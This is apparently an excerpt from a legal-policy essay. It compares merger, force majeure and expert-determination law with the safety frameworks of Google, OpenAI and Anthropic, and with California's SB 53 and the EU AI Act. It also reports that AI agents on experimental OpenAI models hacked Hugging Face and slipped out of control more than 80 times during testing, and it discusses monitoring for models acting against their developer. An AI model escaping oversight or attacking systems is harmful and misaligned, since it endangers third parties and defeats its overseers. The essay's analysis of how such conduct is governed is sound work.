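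A court might then avoid the word "material", because Google's promise to assess each new frontier model does not depend on it. But Google could answer that Gemini 3.1 Pro is a later version of Gemini 3 Pro, since its model card describes it as "based on" that model. If the court accepted this, it would have to decide what "material" means.

Google wrote that it looks for material increases with automated benchmarks in areas that include reasoning and coding. A rise from 31.1% to 84.6% on a reasoning benchmark is very large by that method, and Deep Think's rating on Codeforces, a set of programming contests, was 3,455 against 2,512 for Gemini 3 Pro. But the improvement was uneven. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind upgrades Gemini 3 Deep Think* pointed out that Deep Think scored 81.5% on a test of reasoning about images, and the older model 81.0%. Tyson's contract referred to IBP "taken as whole".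 Google's framework has no such words, so a big gain in one important area could be enough.

The framework also suggests who should replace Strine's reasonable acquirer. Google explained that it reassesses a model because a material change might undermine its reasons for accepting the risks, so the relevant person is someone relying on the November assessment. That person would care more about hacking or weapons than about abstract puzzles, and would find Google's later tests fairly reassuring. In hacking, Deep Think did considerably worse than the same model without it, once Google allowed for the cost of running it. The average score on a set of AI research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27 but was still below Google's warning level. These results can't show that the assessment was unnecessary, though, because they came from the kind of assessment that the trigger is supposed to set off, and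 the need for one has to be judged before its results are known.

*Duration.* An improvement in a model doesn't pass the way a hard winter does for a meatpacker, so this step would have to test whether the gain was real and repeatable. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, verified the score. Gemini 3.1 Pro then scored 77.1%, which Google's chief executive presented as an advance in the model's core reasoning.

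Before outsiders knew about Gemini 3.1 Pro, Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had defended Google on a related point. Models do better when they use more computing power to answer a question, and Brown argued that anyone willing to pay could already have got such results by building a system around an existing model. He thought developers should test a model at that higher level of spending from the start, in which case Deep Think would probably add little to the danger. The English judge's distinction would support this argument, because extra computing power might only reveal what Gemini 3 Pro could already do. Mowshowitz objected that making such a system cheap and easy to use substantially increases what an attacker can do. Brown's argument is also much weaker if the underlying model had changed.

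Google's framework had no exception for new modes or extra computing power, and on Strine's reasoning a party that wants an exception should write one. The wording that most helps Google's case is a remark in brackets that the steps of an assessment need not be repeated "where a previous risk assessment is still appropriate". To rely on that, Google would have to explain why an assessment of Gemini 3 Pro was still appropriate for a system that scored 53 points higher.

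Lamb's rule puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to be excused from its promise. Google could say that it was not asking to be excused, because its duty began only if the increase was material, and that its accuser should have to prove the increase was material. The general rule that Hexion relied on would support Google. An accuser could probably use the published scores to prove that the increase was large enough, but only Google has the records of what it tested and when.

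A court would probably find that the trigger had occurred. It might still find that Google had kept its promise, if the additional evaluations amounted to a risk assessment and Google finished them before February 12. The framework did not require Google to publish them immediately. A judge could order Google to produce the dated test records, which The Midas Project had no power to do.

### What limits the courts

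Nobody took this dispute to court, and it is hard to say who could have. A claimant needs *standing*, a sufficient legal stake in the dispute. Tyson, Hexion and Fresenius each litigated against the other party to a signed contract. A subscriber who used Deep Think also has a contract with Google, but would have trouble showing that the contract included the safety framework or that the missing assessment had caused any harm. The California Attorney General might have acted under SB 53, at least if this was the framework Google had adopted under that law, but then a public official would have decided whether to start a case.

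Courts are also slow compared with AI development, even when they hurry, as the Delaware judges did. Hexion got a ruling in a little over three months. In *Akorn*, the parties prepared for trial in eleven weeks, with 54 witness depositions and 1,892 exhibits, but the ruling still came more than five months after Fresenius withdrew. The English case took over two and a half years. Such delays are tolerable in a merger because the company can still be bought afterward. But Deep Think's users had the new version from the first day, and Google launched its next model within a week. A judge can order a company to stop while the case is heard, but would want strong early evidence before halting a product on which a developer had spent so much.

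The courts have also told lawyers much more about what is not material than about what is. Seventeen years passed between *IBP* and the first Delaware ruling for a buyer on this ground, and such rulings are still very rare. The two cases suggest that a 64% fall in one quarter may not be enough and that a 55% fall over a year may be. These declines differ mainly in duration, so the cases give little guidance on how large a lasting decline must be. Rulings for buyers are rare partly because judges have deliberately made the clause hard to invoke, to hold buyers to their bargains.

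Courts also need the wording to stay the same long enough to build a test over successive cases. Merger lawyers have used much the same clause for decades, so a 2001 ruling still helped decide a 2018 case. Google changed its phrase on April 17, 2026, nine weeks after it released Deep Think, by adding the condition that depends on what "we believe". If somebody had sued on the day of the release and the court had moved as fast as it did for Hexion, the judge would have ruled on wording that Google had already changed.

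## What force majeure law says about clauses that release a party from its promise

Two AI developers have made some of their safety promises depend on what rivals do. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promises to delay development for safety's sake only if it is well ahead or if every competitor at a similar level is careful too. The closest commercial equivalent is the force majeure clause. A party invoking the clause usually has to show that the contract covers the event, that the event was beyond its control and stopped it from performing, and that reasonable efforts would not have solved the problem. It may also have to show that it gave proper notice and could not have foreseen the event.

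### Whether the clause covers the event

Kel Kim ran a roller-skating rink in a former supermarket in Clifton Park, New York. Its lease required liability insurance of $1 million per accident. In late 1985 its insurer announced that it would not renew the policy. Kel Kim said it could find only half the required coverage during the insurance crisis of the time. The landlord told it to fix the problem or leave. Kel Kim relied on a clause that excused delays due to labor disputes, shortages of materials, riots, war, bad weather and "other similar causes beyond the control of such party".

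In *Kel Kim Corp. v. Central Markets, Inc* (1987), the New York Court of Appeals, the state's highest court, ruled for the landlord. It held that a party is ordinarily excused only if the clause specifically includes the event that stopped it, and that general words at the end of a list cover only events of the same kind. The listed events interrupt a business's daily operations. The insurance requirement protected the landlord's finances, so the court considered the loss of coverage a different kind of event. Two judges in the lower appeals court had disagreed. One of them, Mikoll, thought the clause was broad enough to excuse Kel Kim from carrying the full amount of insurance for as long as it could not buy it. Kel Kim had found full coverage by August 1987, before it lost the case.

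A Texas appeals court dealt with a broader clause in 2018. TEC Olmos had agreed to test-drill land that ConocoPhillips leased, and to pay $500,000 if it missed the deadline. Oil prices fell, and TEC Olmos lost its financing and did not drill. The clause listed fires, floods, wars and similar events, followed by "any other cause not enumerated herein" beyond the party's reasonable control. The majority still limited those words to causes like the listed ones. It also held that an unlisted event had to be unforeseeable, and that a fall in oil prices was foreseeable.

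The Texas Real Estate Research Center explains that a party that could have asked for protection against a foreseeable event, but did not, has presumably accepted the loss. If the contract does address the event, courts hold the parties to what they agreed. Brown dissented in *TEC Olmos, LLC v. ConocoPhillips Co* because the contract did not require the event to be unforeseeable, and he thought the majority was adding a term. Lawyers disagree about how far the unforeseeability requirement extends. ALFA International's *Contractual and Extra-Contractual Defenses to Performance During Times of War, Pestilence, Famine* says a party must show that the event was unforeseeable even when the contract lists it.

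The pandemic tested these rules. Phillips, an auction house, had agreed to auction a painting by Rudolf Stingel in New York in May 2020 and had guaranteed the art dealer JN at least $5 million for it. State orders then made the auction illegal. Phillips could end the agreement if circumstances beyond the parties' reasonable control postponed the auction, "including, without limitation," natural disaster, war and terrorist attack. The list did not include pandemics.

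In *JN Contemporary Art LLC v. Phillips Auctioneers LLC* (2022), the Second Circuit, a federal appeals court, ruled for Phillips without deciding whether a pandemic is a natural disaster. It ruled this way because the pandemic and the shutdown orders resembled the events listed in the clause, which disrupt society on a large scale and are not the fault of either party. The law firm Loeb & Loeb suggested in *Second Circuit Signals Broader Interpretation of Catchall Provisions* (2022) that the decision may have made it easier for courts to read general phrases broadly. The change may be smaller than that, because the judges applied the rule from *Kel Kim* and found that a pandemic satisfied it.

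### Cause, effort and notice

An event listed in a force majeure clause excuses a party only if it caused the party's failure to perform. The shipowner MUR had agreed to carry monthly cargoes of bauxite from Guinea to Ukraine for RTI, which would pay in US dollars. In April 2018 the US government imposed sanctions on RTI's parent company that were likely to delay the dollar payments, and MUR suspended the shipments. RTI offered to pay in euros and to cover any loss, but MUR refused. The force majeure clause applied only if MUR could not overcome the problem by reasonable efforts.

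The arbitrators, and later a majority of the Court of Appeal, thought MUR could have overcome the problem by accepting euros. In *RTI Ltd v MUR Shipping BV* (2024), the UK Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. A party that wants to be excused must show that reasonable efforts would not have avoided the failure. But those efforts are meant to achieve what the contract promised, and MUR had a right to dollars. The judges also wanted a predictable rule. If a party had to accept any harmless substitute, courts would have to decide in each case whether the substitute was harmless and as good as what was promised.

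JN similarly argued that Phillips could have included the painting in the remote auction it held in July 2020. The Second Circuit held that Phillips had promised a particular sale in May and owed JN no substitute. JN also suspected that Phillips was using the pandemic as a pretext, but the court held that Phillips's motives were irrelevant if it had the right to terminate. A party may therefore be released by an event it welcomes, so it is important that someone else can check whether the event happened.

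Higher costs rarely count as preventing a party from keeping its promise. In *Kel Kim*, the New York Court of Appeals started from the principle that a party has to keep its promise or pay damages, even if unforeseen circumstances make keeping it burdensome.

Notice gives the other side a chance to check the claim and make other plans. Phillips emailed JN on June 1, 2020, identifying the government orders and the right it was using. In *Wolf Hollow I, L.P. v. El Paso Marketing, L.P.*, a dispute over interruptions to a gas supply, the trial court ruled on notice separately from whether the interruptions were force majeure. How long a party is excused also depends on the clause's wording. Phillips's clause allowed it to end the agreement, whereas Kel Kim's excused a party only "for the period of the delay".

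### OpenAI's clause on rivals' releases

The clause OpenAI announced in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) names the event, a rival's release of a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, so OpenAI would not have to stretch a general phrase to cover it. But "comparable" is vague, and while OpenAI can test how easily a rival's public model gives dangerous help, it can't easily find out how well the rival protects the model from theft.

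To relax its safeguards after a rival's release, OpenAI has to assess that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It doesn't have to show that the release prevents it from keeping them. Suppose a rival releases a model that will help almost anyone make a pathogen. OpenAI could argue that attackers will use that model anyway, so removing its own filters would add little danger. That might be true if the two models were equally capable and equally easy to obtain. If OpenAI's model were more capable, removing the filters could add a great deal of danger.

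OpenAI has given itself the job of making this estimate. Discussing a similar clause that Anthropic used to have, Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that a company wanting to release a model has an incentive to argue that the added risk is small even when it isn't.

OpenAI's clause is closer to commercial practice in its requirements for notice and proof. OpenAI promises to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, and it must "rigorously confirm" that the risks have changed, which puts the burden of proof on the party that wants to be released. But OpenAI itself judges whether it has met that burden, whereas MUR had to persuade arbitrators and then judges.

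OpenAI also promises to stay more protective than the rival. This goes further than the English rule on reasonable efforts, because OpenAI has to keep part of its promise even after the triggering event. But the least careful developer then sets the minimum. If five companies had the same clause and a sixth released a model with almost no safeguards, all five could lower their safeguards to just above the sixth's, provided each judged that its own change added little risk. The announcement contains no promise to restore the safeguards if the rival later improves its own.

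### Anthropic's promises about competitors

Anthropic's first clause on rivals, in 2023, looked much more like force majeure. Both it and the second version kept Anthropic bound by its restrictions unless it had an excuse. As Williams and Freund recount, the company first said it might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version applied if any developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards, and Anthropic would then also invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

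Anthropic reversed this arrangement in February 2026, when it dropped its earlier pause promise. It now starts from a lower level of protection and takes on more only in certain circumstances, which Appendix A of its policy describes in three scenarios. Version 3.4 of the policy, in effect since July 8, was still current when Anthropic (2026) updated its policy page on December 2.

- *Anthropic is in the lead.* It has built, or is about to build, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do so. It will then delay as needed until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.

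- *Competitors are careful.* Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument of the same kind. It will then match or exceed their overall level of protection, as far as it can judge that level, and delay if necessary.

- *A competitor has a better safeguard.* If Anthropic could adopt something as good at a similar cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but won't necessarily delay anything.

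Suppose one rival is close behind and careless. The first scenario doesn't apply because the rival is close, and the second doesn't apply because not every competitor is careful. The appendix then doesn't require Anthropic to delay. OpenAI may relax its safeguards in roughly the same situation, but Anthropic doesn't have to invoke a clause or announce anything. A rival that keeps its safeguards secret could have the same effect, because Anthropic would lack strong evidence that they were adequate.

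The appendix also reverses the usual burden of proof. A party that claims force majeure loses if the evidence is unclear, but in the first scenario unclear evidence frees Anthropic from the duty to delay. Suppose Anthropic thought there was a 70% chance that no rival would have a highly capable model within a year. That is probably not "clear evidence", so the duty would never begin, although Anthropic would probably be well ahead. If the duty had begun, it would end if Anthropic stopped believing it had a lead, even without clear evidence that a rival had caught up. Anthropic also decides whether its own model is highly capable, since the term covers models that it concludes have crossed its threshold for automated research.

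No scenario requires Anthropic to show causation, so a rival close behind would prevent the first duty from arising even if a delay would do no harm. Anthropic also does not have to announce that a scenario has begun or ended. Its Risk Reports partly make up for this. If Anthropic concludes that the industry is creating a high level of risk, and justifies going ahead partly by the danger that other companies' models already pose, it has to explain how its models and safeguards compare with theirs. It also has to describe what it did to warn the public and encourage regulation, which is the nearest thing in the policy to a duty of reasonable efforts. But these reports appear months apart, and a rival's position can change much faster.

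In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had activated part of its policy, according to a Financial Times report summarized in Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026). Crossing a capability threshold would not by itself trigger either promise to delay, because both also depend on the evidence about rivals.

### Whether competition should count as an excuse

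Critics of these clauses can object that competition is an ordinary business risk. Olmos knew that oil prices could fall, and every AI developer, including Anthropic, knows that a rival may catch up. Holden Karnofsky, who led the February rewrite, writes in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy always included a warning that Anthropic might revise away key commitments if other developers did not have similar ones.

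In contract law, this foresight would help the developers. The Texas court required the event to be unforeseeable because Olmos had not listed it, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both listed competition in their promises. If Olmos had listed a fall in oil prices, it would probably have owed nothing. But ConocoPhillips would have seen those words before signing and could have asked for better terms or found another driller. The main reason to enforce a generous excuse is that the other party had this chance to bargain over it, and nobody bargained with OpenAI or Anthropic on behalf of the public.

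The objection is strongest on causation. A rival's progress makes a pause expensive, but a developer can still pause. Eadicicco (2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*) reports that on November 30, 2026, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. It did not wait for its competitors to stop. Pausing releases gives up less than pausing development, which Anthropic's chief executive still calls "both infeasible and undesirable" (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*). Even so, the decision makes it harder to compare competition to a flood that shuts a steel mill.

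The developers' best reply is that a pause would be possible but self-defeating. Anthropic argues that if one company stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible companies would lose their ability to do safety research. Similarly, the Second Circuit noted that a force majeure clause can also release a party when an event has frustrated the purpose of the contract. Someone who rents a balcony to watch a parade can still sit there after the organizers cancel it, but no longer has a reason to. A safety promise would likewise lose its purpose if keeping it made a catastrophe more likely.

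Whether a pause would have that effect depends on how careless the rivals are, how much ground they would gain, and how much safety research needs access to the best models. Anthropic wrote in its July policy that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen". Amodei argues that a leading company can pull others toward better practices, partly because job candidates who choose Anthropic tell the companies they turned down which practices attracted them. But he concedes that a company that isn't in the lead can also do this, though with less effect, and that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

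Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that Anthropic's race to build superintelligence leads others to race. If he is right, Anthropic is partly responsible for how close its rivals are, and a court might doubt that their progress was beyond Anthropic's control.

The argument that a pause can be self-defeating is plausible, but it supports a narrower excuse than either company has written. It applies when a particular rival is close, takes fewer precautions, and would move ahead during a pause. Under force majeure law, the developer would normally have to prove all of this. OpenAI has promised to confirm that the rival's safeguards are weaker, but not that keeping its own safeguards would make anyone less safe. Anthropic can go ahead without proving any of it.

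## The view that a public authority should decide

A public authority could enforce a safety promise on behalf of people who had no chance to bargain over it but bear most of the risk. A company that releases a dangerous model early keeps the revenue, while the damage from a cyberattack or an engineered disease would fall mostly on strangers. California Attorney General Rob Bonta made this argument when he sued OpenAI in November 2026, writing in his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* that internet users should not have to pay to protect themselves from AI companies' unsafe experiments.

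An authority can also demand evidence. When The Midas Project wanted to know how Google had assessed Deep Think, it had to ask the press office. An attorney general can use a subpoena to order a company to hand over documents before any trial begins, and doesn't need to have a contract with the company or to have been personally harmed by it.

Officials have weaknesses as judges, however. Few of them can evaluate a model's hacking ability without help, and they have interests of their own. California's Attorney General, for example, is elected in a state where many of the leading AI companies are based.

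### What the laws provide

California's governor signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *California Enacts AI Safety Transparency Regulation TFAIA SB 53* (2025). The law requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, update it every year, and report their assessments of catastrophic risk to the state, as the law firm ZwillGen (2025) explains. It defines a catastrophe as an incident that causes more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage. Each developer must describe the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities, but the law doesn't set any.

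Only the Attorney General can seek the law's civil penalties. Steptoe's *California is instituting new compliance obligations under the first AI Safety Act* lists failing to publish a framework and failing to report a serious safety incident among the violations. Failing to follow the published framework is a separate violation. Employees can sue if their employer retaliates against them for reporting a danger.

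SB 53 therefore makes the developer's own wording binding and lets the developer apply it first. The company writes the threshold, runs the tests and decides whether its model has reached that threshold. The Attorney General gets involved only if they suspect that the company has broken its own rules, and can't declare a model "High" unless a judge agrees.

The Midas Project notes that New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish frameworks and follow them. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025, and it is due to take effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would also have prohibited developers from deploying a model that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". The amendments Hochul negotiated removed that test, which a court could have applied without relying on the developer's thresholds.

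European Union law gives an authority more to decide. Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, meaning large-scale risks to things like public health and safety. Developers can show they comply by following a Code of Practice, under which each writes and follows its own framework. But the duty to reduce the risks comes from the Act itself, so a developer could follow its framework and still break the law.

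The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises these developers. The Commission can enforce their duties under the Act from August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, test a model itself or through outside experts, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model. It can fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission also decides whether a model poses systemic risk. The Act presumes that it does if training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. The developer must notify the Commission and can argue that its model is an exception, but the Commission makes the decision. It can also designate a model trained with fewer operations. The designation determines which duties apply, but not whether the model has reached "Critical" in OpenAI's sense.

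In the United States, federal law could override the state AI laws. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC's Inquiry into State AI Preemption* (2025), Congress rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing these laws in July 2025. The Federal Communications Commission then suggested that it might override them by regulation, which Bonta and 23 other attorneys general opposed. In March 2026 the White House recommended pre-empting state AI laws but did not propose a federal requirement to publish a safety framework.

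A recommendation can't displace a state law; only an act of Congress, a valid federal regulation or a court ruling can. Duball reports in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* that, by October 2026, companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had laid out. If Congress replaced SB 53 with this kind of self-regulation, developers in the United States would again be the only judges of their own frameworks, except where general consumer law could apply.

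### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex in February 2026, about five weeks after SB 53 took effect. It was the first OpenAI model to pass the warning levels on all three of the company's main hacking tests. It completed 80% of the scenarios in one test, a set of attacks on simulated networks, up from 53% for its predecessor. OpenAI treated it as High for cybersecurity and added protections against malicious users, such as monitoring conversations and checking the identity of people who often made risky requests.

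The dispute was about a different danger, that the model might act against OpenAI while the company's staff were using it. OpenAI monitored internal use of the model, but only after the fact. It admitted in the system card that this would not be adequate for a Safeguards Report, where it must show that its protections are good enough.

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking its framework and therefore violating SB 53. OpenAI told Nolan it was "confident in our compliance". The Midas Project argued that OpenAI should have clarified any unclear rule before releasing the model. Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, also concluded that the wording was unambiguous.

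The wording comes from the row for High cybersecurity capability in a table in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. In the risk column, OpenAI says that models could make cyberattacks much more common and that, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, they could get around the company's own controls. In the safeguards column, OpenAI requires protections against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" but doesn't mention autonomy.

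The Midas Project reads the safeguards column broadly, on its own terms, while OpenAI reads it narrowly, by also applying the condition about autonomy from the risk column.

### Which reading is better

Courts usually start with the wording, and the wording here supports the broad reading. In the safeguards column, OpenAI required protections against misuse only for external deployment, and protections against misalignment only for large-scale internal deployment. If it had wanted a further condition about autonomy, it could have added it there.

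The table's purpose favors OpenAI. The column's heading calls the safeguards "risk-specific", and OpenAI's procedure is to identify the plausible ways a model could cause severe harm and then choose safeguards for each. A model that can't work for long without direction may be unable to carry out the sabotage that the safeguards are meant to stop, in which case requiring them would achieve little.

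A court would also read the document as a whole. In a separate table, OpenAI lists long-range autonomy as an ability that needs more research, and responds by requiring a misalignment safeguards report "if a model has High or Critical capabilities" in any tracked category. Taken literally, this supports the broad reading. But OpenAI could answer that the entry applies only to models with long-range autonomy. The literal reading would also require a report for every model that is High only for biology, although the main table lists no misalignment safeguards for such models.

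OpenAI would find it harder to explain another passage, which lists the claims it might make to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. The first is that the model cannot carry out tasks autonomously. If a lack of autonomy meant that no protections were necessary, OpenAI would hardly need to list it as a way of showing that the protections were sufficient. Courts generally prefer a reading that gives every part of a document some effect.

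This passage also suggests that the broad reading is less demanding than it sounds. OpenAI could have argued in a Safeguards Report that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked autonomy, described the limits of its evidence, and asked the Safety Advisory Group to assess the argument. OpenAI says the group confirmed that the model had not shown long-range autonomy, but the formal report seems to be missing.

OpenAI's statement of what it had meant would probably carry little weight. American courts mostly ask what a reasonable reader would take the words to mean, and OpenAI explained its intention only when it was releasing a model that the broad reading would have affected. Drafts or emails from April 2025, when OpenAI wrote the table, would be much better evidence, and the Attorney General could demand them.

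If doubt remains after all this, a court can read the wording against whoever drafted it, which favors the broad reading. Section 1654 of California's Civil Code applies this rule, called *contra proferentem*, to contracts as a last resort, against the party that caused the uncertainty. An insurer that writes an unclear exclusion usually has to pay the claim. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* also favors the broad reading, because it says courts should generally prefer a reasonable meaning that serves the public interest.

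A safety framework isn't a contract, so neither rule strictly applies. OpenAI could also point out that SB 53 imposes penalties, and that courts often resolve doubts about a penal law in the defendant's favor because defendants deserve fair warning of what is illegal. But the reason for reading a contract against its drafter is stronger here than in most contracts. OpenAI wrote every word itself and could have changed the table at any time, so it can't easily complain that it lacked fair warning.

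The broad reading is therefore better, though OpenAI's is not absurd. SB 53's exemption for reasonable statements made in good faith might protect what OpenAI told the public about its compliance, but it would not excuse a failure to follow the framework. The penalty might still be small, because the law ties the amount to the severity of the violation.

Even on the narrow reading, OpenAI would have a problem. It defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without human direction. One of the two ways a model can reach High for cybersecurity is by automating such attacks from start to finish, and OpenAI said it could not rule out that GPT-5.3-Codex could do this. A model that reached High this way would seem to have long-range autonomy almost by definition.

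The test results were mixed. OpenAI wrote that the simulated attacks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a government testing body, saw the model still making progress on difficult hacking tasks after tens of hours. But Irregular, a security company, found that the model solved none of the challenges in a test of planning and carrying out multi-stage attacks.

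No authority appears to have announced a decision on any of this. A week after the accusation, Bonta said he was building an AI accountability program (Reuters, *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*, 2026). In July, experts again questioned whether OpenAI had properly implemented its safeguards against misalignment, as Nolan reported. If the Attorney General had obtained a ruling in the spring, OpenAI would have known by July what its table required.

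### Whether legal force makes companies promise less

Reading a promise against its drafter gives the drafter a reason to promise less next time, and SB 53 creates a similar incentive. A company that promises in its legal framework to halt development at some threshold risks a penalty if it breaks the promise, whereas breaking the same promise in a voluntary document would mainly put its reputation at risk. The company can also leave the promise out altogether, because SB 53 requires a framework to cover certain topics but doesn't require a commitment to halt.

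Anthropic had supported SB 53, but shortly before the law took effect it published a separate legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, instead of submitting its Responsible Scaling Policy. Tyler Johnston, founder of The Midas Project, told Nolan in February that SB 53 sets a low minimum standard because a company can choose its own plan and change it as needed.

OpenAI's legal document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, applies "relevant parts" of the Preparedness Framework. If the argument about GPT-5.3-Codex arose again, the Attorney General would probably first have to show that the newer document contained the disputed promise.

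The timing suggests that the companies were responding to the law, but it doesn't show that they would have made stronger binding promises without it. Before SB 53, none of these promises was binding in this way. A company might also want a separate document because its main framework is hard to match to several laws at once. Google appears to have kept its commitments together, so legal force doesn't always lead companies to separate them.

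The law also broadened OpenAI's coverage in one respect. OpenAI dropped persuasion from the Preparedness Framework in 2025 because it did not fit the company's definition of severe harm, and left it to other policies. The Frontier Governance Framework covers "harmful manipulation", hacking, weapons and loss of control, the four subjects that the EU's Code requires signatories to assess. An authority that specifies what a framework must cover can therefore make a company address a risk it had left out, although this doesn't ensure that the company promises to do much about it.

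### What the attorneys general did after July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models attacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts open-source AI models. By early August, a group of 15 state attorneys general, led by Iowa's, had told OpenAI to preserve everything related to the attack, according to MLex's *US state AGs tell OpenAI to preserve materials* (2026). They wanted records about the model and how the company discovered the attack (City & State PA, 2026). Disputes over a trigger often depend on what a developer knew about a model's abilities and when it knew, which such records could show.

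Alabama issued a subpoena later that month (Alabama Attorney General, *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman*, 2026). California opened a formal investigation and served a subpoena at the end of September (California Attorney General, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena*, 2026). California Attorney General Bonta sued on November 16.

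The title page of California Attorney General Bonta's complaint against OpenAI cites two older laws, on unfair competition and public nuisance, rather than SB 53. Unfair competition law prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Public nuisance law lets officials ask a court to stop an activity that endangers a community. Bonta alleges that OpenAI misled the public by saying it tested its models in secure environments with robust monitoring, because OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". No court has ruled on these claims yet. OpenAI said in August that it was investigating the attack with Hugging Face and would add stronger safeguards.

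Under these laws a court can ask whether OpenAI's statements misled people and whether its testing put them in danger, without deciding whether a model was High or Critical. The laws could also weaken the advantage of keeping strong promises out of the legal document, because a company that advertises a voluntary safeguard and doesn't use it may be deceiving the public. But a company that openly says it has judged a model to be below a threshold, and honestly believes it, would be harder to accuse of deception, so the meaning of the vague term would matter again.

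Private groups have tried the same approach. On November 12 Public Citizen and three other advocacy organizations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX, in the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). Under California's unfair competition law, private plaintiffs must show that they lost money or property because of the practice they challenge. The Attorney General does not have to show this, which is a practical reason to give this job to an official.

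General consumer law is usually enforced after the harm has happened. Bonta sued four months after the attack, when the agents had already reached other organizations' computers. An authority that could rule on a threshold before a company ran such tests might prevent the harm, but neither SB 53 nor the laws in his complaint require a developer to get official approval first.

California has also had trouble obtaining evidence. According to Bonta, OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing but refused to give details of all the incidents it knew of. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes Bonta's complaint that the company answered subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and a few dozen redacted messages. If a company resists a subpoena, the Attorney General can ask a judge to enforce it,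 but the company may release several more models before the state sees its test records.

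## The view that an independent body should decide

A developer could agree in advance to let an outside body decide whether its models have reached a threshold, and promise to give that body the evidence. The body could then rule before a release, without needing a subpoena or waiting for harm to occur. No leading developer has given an outsider this power over its thresholds. When OpenAI and its critics disagreed about GPT-5.3-Codex, The Midas Project noted that no independent body could settle such a dispute before the model's release.

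An independent body is attractive because it could combine a developer's expertise and speed with a judge's lack of any stake in the answer. It could employ people who know how to test models, keep them on call, and pay them the same whatever they decide. Businesses have created several bodies with some of these qualities, usually because a lot of money depended on a few disputed words.

### Expert determination in company sales

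In an *expert determination*, a named specialist decides one defined question without a trial, and the decision is usually binding. It is common in company sales because the final price often depends on figures that nobody knows until the sale is complete. The buyer and seller name an accounting firm to settle any disagreement about those figures.

In 2016 Informa, a British events and publishing group, agreed to buy the American company Penton for $1.56 billion in cash and shares. The two sides also agreed to share the benefit of tax deductions produced by the sale. Informa had to pay the seller any refund from deductions it applied to the period before the sale, but 40% of the benefit from those it applied afterward. It applied $40 million of deductions to the earlier period and expected to owe the seller about $600,000. Applying them to the later period would have cost it roughly $16 million.

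The contract gave such disputes to Ernst & Young. The parties agreed on the question and on which accountants would answer it. But the seller wanted to show the accountants documents from the negotiations, Informa objected, and the seller sued.

Laster (2018), in *Penton Business Media Holdings, LLC v. Informa PLC*, distinguished an expert from an arbitrator. An arbitrator takes the place of a judge and normally decides every issue of fact and law in the dispute. An expert uses specialist knowledge to settle a particular fact, and a court decides how far the expert's authority extends unless the contract leaves that to the expert. Penton's contract said the accountants were "acting as an accounting expert only and not as an arbitrator", so Laster interpreted the contract himself and held that they could not consider the documents. His ruling came more than seven months after the seller sued,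 while the accountants would have had 45 days to answer the actual question.

The expert's question can be very narrow. Chicago Bridge & Iron sold its nuclear construction business to Westinghouse for nothing up front, with the price to be adjusted later for changes in working capital, roughly the money tied up in daily operations. An independent auditor was to settle disagreements about the adjustment within 30 days, using only written submissions. Westinghouse argued that Chicago Bridge's past accounts had broken accounting rules, and wanted the auditor to decide that too. The dispute was worth $2 billion, according to *Chicago Bridge & Iron Company N.V. v. Westinghouse Electric Company LLC*, an account by Ross Aronstam & Moritz, one of the law firms that represented Chicago Bridge.

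The Delaware Supreme Court ruled in 2017 that the auditor could not hear the argument, because a procedure for correcting a few months' figures could not be used to reopen the whole price. The court called the adjustment "an important, but narrow, subordinate, and cabined remedy" for what had happened between signing and closing (quoted in Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Delaware Supreme Court Reverses Chancellor’s Chicago Bridge Ruling*, 2017).

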